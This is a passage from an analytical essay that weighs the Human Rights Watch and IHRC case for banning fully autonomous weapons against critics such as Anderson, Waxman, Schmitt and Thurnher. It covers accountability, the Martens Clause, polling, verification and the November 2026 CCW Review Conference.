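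Human Rights Watch and IHRC don't raise this difficulty. They answer that some users would disregard the duty because they have little respect for the law or are desperate. An obvious objection is that those users could also ignore a ban.

That response is nearly decisive when a government has no respect for the law. A ban could still make the weapons harder to buy, and the drafters hope that stigma would add political pressure, but a determined government could build its own. The drafters have a better case about armies that normally obey the law. A commander in a desperate battle cannot launch a weapon that the country never built, so a ban could remove the temptation years in advance. How well this works depends on how quickly an army could produce the weapon once it decided to use it. If a remotely operated drone needed only new software to start choosing its own targets, the ban would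 do little to reduce the temptation.

### Claim 6: who would answer for an unlawful killing?

"Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" accepts that existing law covers the easy cases. A commander who intentionally sends a weapon somewhere it is clearly unfit to operate is responsible for the result, and a programmer who deliberately builds a machine to commit war crimes is liable too. The paper's concern is a machine that everyone meant to behave lawfully but that still fires on people any reasonable soldier would have recognised as civilians.

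The robot cannot answer for the killing, because punishment means nothing to a machine that feels neither pain nor shame.

The commander is the most likely defendant. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" applies this test with the robot as the subordinate. The commander could not foresee the attack, so could not prevent it, and could not punish the machine.

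Treating a weapon as a subordinate is awkward, and a prosecutor would more naturally charge the commander with carrying out the attack, but that charge may be harder to prove. The relevant crime in Additional Protocol I, which the paper quotes, is wilfully launching an indiscriminate attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause excessive harm. The "should have known" test is for people who supervise others. A commander who was merely careless about what a weapon would do might therefore escape conviction, which is probably a better argument for an accountability gap than the one in the paper.

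Programmers and manufacturers are even less likely to face prosecution. Schmitt and Thurnher, who disagree with the paper on most points, call charging designers with war crimes "spurious" unless the designers specifically built the system to commit one. Victims could try a civil suit, but the US federal government has kept its immunity from lawsuits over discretionary decisions and wartime combat activities, and courts have extended this protection to military contractors. The paper predicts that this immunity will block most suits over autonomous weapons, and adds that many victims of war lack the money and access to bring a case.

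"Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" also argues that holding manufacturers liable could be unfair, because they may be unable to foresee what their machines will do. It quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compares this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The comparison seems too kind to manufacturers, who decide what to build and when it is ready to sell.

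Schmitt and Thurnher assign responsibility at the launch. In their view, an operator who sends a machine that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has any superior who ordered it. Thilo Marauhn, a law professor at the University of Giessen, took a similar view in Geneva on 15 May 2014, calling the launch "the decisive point in time" for establishing responsibility. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the campaign for a ban, objected that this treats the launch as the final decision, although the machine has yet to make its own. Australia's delegation asked what happens to command responsibility when an existing guided weapon unexpectedly misses its target.

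Part of this dispute is about when to judge an attack, as in the earlier example of the bus beside the tank. If the attack is judged when the weapon fires, the passengers' deaths were unlawful but nobody is guilty of them. If it is judged at launch, the deaths were not unlawful, so there is nothing to answer for. Placing responsibility at the launch closes this part of the gap only by definition, which would be little comfort to the passengers' families.

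But ordinary warfare has a similar accountability gap, since a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake commits no war crime either. With an autonomous weapon, an army mainly loses the chance to discipline a soldier whose mistake was unreasonable. The paper also leaves out the responsibility of states. Sweden reminded the Geneva meeting that states are responsible for how they use these weapons, and Additional Protocol I can require a party to a conflict to pay compensation for violations. Compensation doesn't punish any individual, but it would give victims more than the paper's answer implies.

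States could close the remaining gap without a ban. Under claim 1, the drafters suggest that a treaty could hold anyone who broke the ban responsible for the weapon's actions. States could write a similar rule for weapons they allow, making the commander who launches one liable for harm caused carelessly as well as knowingly.

Putting a human nominally in charge would not be enough. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, draw on research into human control to argue that the person must understand what the system is doing and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Someone who approves a new target from the machine every few seconds would be easy to blame but may have had little real choice.

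### Claim 7: what the Martens Clause requires

The Martens Clause, with its appeal to humanity and the public conscience, first appeared in a Hague Convention of 1899 and is now part of Additional Protocol I. Lawyers disagree about how much it does:

- **An independent standard.** A weapon that offends humanity or the public conscience is unlawful for that reason alone. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews takes this view of weapons that existing rules do not cover.
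- **An aid to interpretation.** Where a rule is unclear, lawyers should prefer the more humane meaning. Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist, described the clause in this way. If it were unclear whether "feasible" precautions include human supervision, for example, the clause would favour including it.
- **A gap-filler.** The clause matters only where treaties run out. Schmitt and Thurnher call it a "failsafe" and think it extremely unlikely that a modern weapon would violate it while complying with all other law.

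Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that the Martens Clause is an independent standard, but say that it should at least guide interpretation. In Geneva, Heyns called autonomous weapons the "exact kind of situation" for which the clause exists, while Melzer said it was not a binding rule and Waxman said it added no requirements. The American delegation said that the clause only restates customary principles where no specific law exists.

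"Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" quotes a US military tribunal at Nuremberg, which called the Martens Clause a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific provisions do not cover. The paper says autonomous weapons are such a case because only general rules, such as distinction, apply to them. Schmitt and Thurnher think general rules are coverage enough, but those rules cover every weapon, so the clause would almost never apply. On the paper's reading, every new weapon would fall into a gap until a treaty mentioned it. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the clause had been an effective way of dealing with rapidly changing military technology. This makes the clause hard to dismiss as obsolete, but it doesn't settle what the clause forbids.

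On the principles of humanity, "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" mostly repeats its doubts about whether machines can protect civilians and feel compassion, so this part of the argument is only as good as the paper's answers to claims 2 and 5. Its new evidence is an opinion poll, which it uses to gauge the public conscience.

### Polling the public conscience

"Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" reports that 68 percent of Americans with a view opposed fully autonomous weapons in 2013 and 32 percent favoured them. The figures come from a survey of 1,000 people that the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned from the polling company YouGov. In the raw results, published in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013), 39 percent were strongly opposed, 16 percent somewhat opposed, 16 percent somewhat in favour, 10 percent strongly in favour and 18 percent not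 sure. So 55 percent of the whole sample opposed the weapons and 26 percent favoured them. The paper says openly that its figures leave out the undecided, and a footnote adds that many of them preferred caution.

That footnote relies on written comments, some of which Carpenter quotes in Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). One undecided person wrote, "It sounds like something I would oppose." The comments are plausible evidence of unease, but not enough to count everyone who wrote them as an opponent.

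The paper also reports that 73 percent of active-duty military personnel were opposed, but this figure deserves very little weight. Active-duty troops made up roughly 0.6 percent of American adults at the time, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about six of them. Even if YouGov reached several times as many, a few different answers would change the percentage considerably, and eight opponents out of eleven respondents would be enough to produce it.

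Carpenter asked half the survey's sample about "lethal robots" and the other half about "robotic weapons", and found almost no difference in their answers, as she explains in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* The campaign's dramatic vocabulary therefore probably did not cause the result. She also asked people for their reasons, because a dictate of conscience ought to be more than a preference. Supporters of the weapons mostly wanted to protect American troops, she reports in Good Authority, while most opponents gave moral or humanitarian reasons. Hardly anyone mentioned that robots might commit fewer war crimes.

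Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, then tested how firm the opposition was. In an experiment published in 2016, people asked a neutral question opposed the weapons by 48 percent to 38 percent, with 15 percent unsure. Support rose when Horowitz told other participants that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) concludes that opinion is still malleable and that it is "too early" to say the weapons violate the public conscience.

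In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objects that Horowitz's experiment gave people reasons to support the weapons but none to oppose them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz replies that some participants read that the weapons were no more effective than others, but concedes that none read that they were less effective. He left that version out because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons to begin with.

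Both are right about what they measured. Horowitz shows that a government could probably win support for the weapons by presenting them as necessary. But the laws of war exist largely to restrain people who have a strong military reason to do something, so a moral objection doesn't lose its legal relevance because some people abandon it when their own troops are in danger. The American delegation raised a more basic objection in 2014, that the law would change whenever public opinion did. A single poll is a poor basis for declaring a weapon illegal, but consistent opposition over many years and in many countries would be harder to dismiss.

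An Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries in December 2020 found that 62 percent opposed using fully autonomous weapons, 21 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the poll, and the sample represented the general population in only 18 of the countries.

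Later work suggests that the opposition is widespread but that people have different reasons for it. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) find that moral conviction is common among Americans, but that some attitudes depend on results, especially whether the weapons protect civilians. People with these attitudes might change their minds if the weapons proved better than soldiers.

In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system had the least support in every country, although the public did not reject military AI in general. The results fit the idea that people object specifically to machines killing on their own, but the survey compared different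 uses and did not measure support for a ban. Calling the lethal machine a "defense system" may have made it sound more acceptable. The survey did not include Russia, Israel, India or Ukraine.

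## Why a ban, why early, and could it work?

Gaps in existing law don't by themselves justify a ban, because states could wait until they understand the technology better (claim 8) or fill the gaps with milder rules (claim 10), as critics recommend. Critics also doubt that governments would ever agree to a ban (claim 11) and worry that one would hold back civilian technology (claim 12).

### Claim 8: acting before the evidence is in

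Anderson and Waxman point out that research into machine decision-making is only a couple of decades old. They think governments should not rule out in advance weapons that might make targeting more precise. Human Rights Watch and IHRC reply that better technology would not affect the accountability gap, the moral objection or the danger of an arms race. They also argue for acting early because governments that have invested heavily in a weapon are reluctant to give it up, especially if their rivals are deploying it. Armies might also field the machines before the software was ready, so that engineers learned of its failures only after civilians had died.

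The point about unready software is good, but it also supports much stricter testing. The point about reluctance is hard to reconcile with the answer to claim 11, which presents the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons as successes. States already had all of these weapons, and members of the landmine treaty destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The drafters could respond that the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but this would weaken their answer to claim 11.

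The formal argument for acting early uses the precautionary principle, which the drafters take from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, the declaration tells states not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The drafters adapt this to weapons in three steps:

- **Serious or irreversible harm.** The weapons would transform war and be difficult to eliminate once armies had them.
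- **Scientific uncertainty.** Nobody has proved that technology cannot fix the problems, but nobody has proved that it can.
- **Affordable prevention.** Negotiating and implementing a treaty would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent.

The last step is flawed because it considers only the effort that diplomacy would take. If the critics are right, the main harms of a ban would be the deaths of soldiers and civilians whom better weapons might have saved, and the disadvantage of facing an enemy who ignored the ban. Those harms are also uncertain, and some would be irreversible, so a critic could use the same principle to argue against giving up the technology.

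A mistaken ban on fully autonomous weapons would be easier to correct than a mistaken deployment. A state can leave a treaty after giving notice, but nobody can easily recall software that has spread to dozens of armies and armed groups. This is a fairly strong reason to hold back for now, although "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" doesn't quite use it. It supports a moratorium at least as well as a permanent ban.

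### Would a ban still be preemptive?

*Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) says that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. By 2026, supporters of new rules were stressing the opposite. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality", and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to "growing reports" of their deployment. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) mentions alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

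It is less clear how common fully autonomous weapons are, partly because people use the name for different machines. Some drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last stretch after a pilot has picked the target, so they still work when jamming cuts the radio link. Other software suggests targets for an officer to approve. Neither is fully autonomous in the 2014 paper's sense if the person makes a real choice. Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives onto an enemy radar it has found by itself, probably is fully autonomous. It has been in service since the 1990s, so a ban would not have been strictly preemptive even in 2014.

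ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have been used in "select instances" but not rolled out widely. This is the most useful estimate for newer weapons. Activists have every reason to emphasise how far the weapons have spread, so their statement that use is not yet widespread is fairly credible. A ban agreed now would come after the first use but probably before mass use, and could still prevent a great deal. But some governments would have to give up weapons they already own, which "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" predicted would be difficult.

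### Claim 10: a ban or rules for use?

Some critics would allow autonomous weapons in certain places or for certain purposes. Krishnan proposed in 2009 that states permit defensive systems, restrict offensive ones heavily and prohibit a few types outright, such as self-replicating robots. Anderson and Waxman prefer to start with looser, shared expectations about acceptable conduct that grow out of practice, and they want governments to be more open about how they develop and use the technology.

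Human Rights Watch and IHRC claim three advantages for a ban. Two of them, less misuse and greater stigma, also appear in their answers to claims 1 and 4. The third is easier enforcement, because nobody would have to decide case by case whether a use was allowed. The two groups doubt that informal norms would constrain a government at war, or that armies would be open about secret technology. They predict that the weapons would be in service by the time any norms had formed.

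That prediction looks accurate in 2026, since the weapons have reached the battlefield and governments still have not agreed how to use them. Anderson and Waxman could fairly answer that twelve years of treaty talks have not produced an agreement either.

The claim about enforcement is much weaker. "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" points out that if regulations restricted the weapons in populated areas, states would argue over what counts as a "populated area". A ban avoids that argument but creates another, over whether a person or a machine chose the target. The paper does not discuss how anyone would verify compliance.

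A drone that attacks on a program's order can have the same frame, camera and explosive charge as one that attacks on a pilot's order. A factory inspector would see no difference between them, and the army could install the program after the inspection. The wreckage might not help either. An unexploded bomblet is good evidence that somebody used a cluster munition, but a burnt drone reveals little about whether a person or a program picked its target. If jamming had blocked all radio signals in the area, investigators might infer that the drone was acting alone, but a pilot could still have controlled it through a long fibre-optic cable, as some now do.

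A treaty could require armies to record every human authorisation in a form that is hard to alter. But armies would still hold the records, and would have sound military reasons not to show them to outsiders.

Regulation would also be hard to verify, because a limit on how long a weapon may search is set in software too. The difficulty of verification therefore doesn't favor regulation, but it removes much of the ban's supposed advantage in enforcement. It also weakens the argument from stigma, because a government can deny a violation that nobody can prove. The landmine treaty has achieved a lot without a standing inspectorate, but mines stay in the ground, where people can find them.

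### From a total ban to a mixed treaty

The campaign later changed its demands. In November 2017 it still wanted a protocol by the end of 2019 that would ban development, production and use (Stop Killer Robots, *Support grows for new international law on killer robots*). In June 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) asked CCW states for an instrument that would require meaningful human control "and thereby prohibit fully autonomous weapons". By 2021 the campaign was asking for a "legally binding framework" (Stop Killer Robots, *Momentum towards a new legal framework*).

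Human Rights Watch (2022), in a report published with the Harvard clinic, described a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that humans keep control of them.

One likely reason for the change is that the 2022 proposal covers all autonomous weapons, while the 2014 paper dealt with fully autonomous ones. Banning them all would include the missile defences that ships already carry. Diplomacy probably mattered too. Human control was the main point of agreement in Geneva in 2014, and a government that would never vote for a ban might accept a duty to keep humans in control.

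This is only partly a concession to the critics. The central prohibition is close to the old one, because both depend on the absence of meaningful human control. The rule against targeting people is in one respect stricter, since it would forbid a sentry gun that shot only enemy soldiers in a place with no civilians. But the new proposal gives up the simplicity that the drafters praised in 2014, because a treaty that regulates some systems requires monitors to decide case by case. Its overall structure has much in common with what Krishnan recommended in 2009.

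### Claim 11: three precedents

Anderson and Waxman call a complete ban "unrealistic" and expect legal prohibitions on military technology to fail. Human Rights Watch and IHRC answer that opponents used to say the same about landmines and cluster munitions. This fairly answers anyone who thinks such treaties are impossible, but the precedents are evidence for different things.

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for banning a weapon early. States agreed to it in 1995, before any army had deployed the lasers. But it is narrower than the ban "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" proposes. The paper describes it as covering the use and transfer of lasers intended to blind people permanently, so it doesn't extend to development or production. States also gave up relatively little by accepting it. Armies could keep their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and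 they had plenty of other ways to disable enemy soldiers. Autonomy could be useful in almost any weapon, so states would give up much more by accepting a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

The treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) ban weapons that armies valued and used. "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" credits the CCW as an "incubator" for both. That is generous, because CCW states could not agree to ban either weapon, and supporters of a ban left to negotiate elsewhere, where they did not need the consent of the United States, Russia or China. The two treaties are good precedents for an agreement among willing governments, but much weaker ones for an agreement that binds the leading military powers.

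Both treaties have since lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and feared an attack. These withdrawals are a problem for the argument that a ban keeps weapons away from law-abiding armies in dire circumstances, because governments that generally respect the laws of war withdrew before those circumstances arose.

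Even so, most members stayed in the mine treaty. A country that leaves must still buy or make mines before it can lay them, whereas a drone might need only new software to become fully autonomous.

### The Pentagon's "de facto moratorium"

"Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots" cites the US Department of Defense directive of November 2012 as further evidence that a ban was realistic. It describes the directive as a "de facto moratorium" that prohibits using fully autonomous systems to deliver lethal force for up to ten years.

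The directive did not prohibit this. It let the armed forces develop some systems under ordinary procedures, including human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, as long as these did not select people as targets. Most other autonomous weapons needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The ten years came from the directive's expiry date, not from any limit on how long a weapon would stay forbidden. The directive could reasonably be called a demanding approval process, but it was not a moratorium, which would not let officials approve exceptions whenever they seemed useful.

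The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023 with a version that kept the senior review and again contained no ban. The new version also slightly widened the exemptions to include supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In November 2026 the United States opposed legally binding international rules, Reuters reported. The 2012 policy was therefore not the first step toward a ban that the drafters had hoped for.

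### The Review Conference of November 2026

By 2022, Human Rights Watch had concluded that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty, blaming its consensus rule, lack of deadlines, lack of a shared purpose, and threats to inclusive participation. In 2023, the members nevertheless gave an expert group the new task of drafting "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

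Support for new law had grown enormously since 2014, when five states called for a ban. The various totals measure different things:

- 130 states have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which monitors government positions.
- 98 states supported one halfway through the Review Conference, by the campaign's count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.
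- 76 states were ready by September to negotiate from the expert group's text. Automated Decision Research had counted only 46 at the end of 2025. Of the 76, 70 are CCW members, a majority of the 128.
- 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records.

None of these is a count of states that want a total ban, because a binding instrument might mostly regulate.

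Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and that its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. When the talks ended early on Saturday 21 November, the members had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the work to identify which weapons the laws of war forbid and which states could regulate instead.

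The change of verb to "elaborate" probably matters less than the campaigners' disappointment suggests. The UN committee on cybercrime was also told to "elaborate" a convention, and it produced a treaty in 2024. The more serious weaknesses are that any single member can still block the result and that the rules may turn out to be optional, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) points out.

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a significant achievement, though Nakamitsu acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law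 told Reuters that the result "could have been much worse".

Supporters have two ways around a veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of members can call a negotiating conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained in a briefing before the meeting. The campaign put the threshold at 65, and 70 members had already said they were ready to negotiate. But outvoting Russia and the United States is harder than declaring readiness, and a conference does not guarantee an agreement. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did over landmines and cluster munitions.

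Anderson and Waxman have so far been right about a comprehensive ban that includes the major military powers. A treaty among willing states is realistic and might create some stigma. But the United States, Russia and Israel could stay outside it, so it would do much less to prevent the arms race that was one of the drafters' main reasons for acting early.

### Claim 12: would a ban hold back civilian technology?

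Anderson and Waxman fear that a ban on development would extend to components that "could lead to" autonomous weapons, and so to research with peaceful uses. The Czech and French delegations raised the worry about civilian technology in Geneva in 2014. Human Rights Watch and IHRC answer that the ban would cover only technology that is usable solely in fully autonomous weapons or explicitly intended for them. Under that limit, the ban would not cover self-driving cars or remote-controlled armed drones.

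A general image-recognition model passes this test easily. Suppose a company trains one on millions of photographs to label cars, dogs and bicycles. The ban doesn't apply, because the model has many other uses and the company has no weapon in mind. A military contractor then trains it further to recognise tanks and shows the results to a drone pilot. The ban still doesn't apply, because the pilot decides whether to fire. Finally, a programmer connects the model's output to the firing mechanism. Only this last step is clearly illegal, and it may be by far the easiest.

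The answer deals well with the objection, because a prohibition this narrow would hardly disturb civilian research. But it would also let an army legally develop nearly everything it needed for an autonomous weapon and leave the last step until a war began. The part about explicit intention would cover a government that signed a contract for a fully autonomous weapon, which is what the drafters most want to stop, but it would be unlikely to cover one that ordered a remotely piloted drone with very good target recognition and left the rest out of the contract.

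Broadening the test to cover anything that might contribute to such a weapon would close this loophole, but it would also make Anderson and Waxman's objection correct. States could instead restrict only the finished weapon, for example by requiring armies to test their drones with a human authorising each attack and to report any change that removes the human. That would protect civilian research just as well, but it would depend on software checks that governments have not yet worked out how to do.
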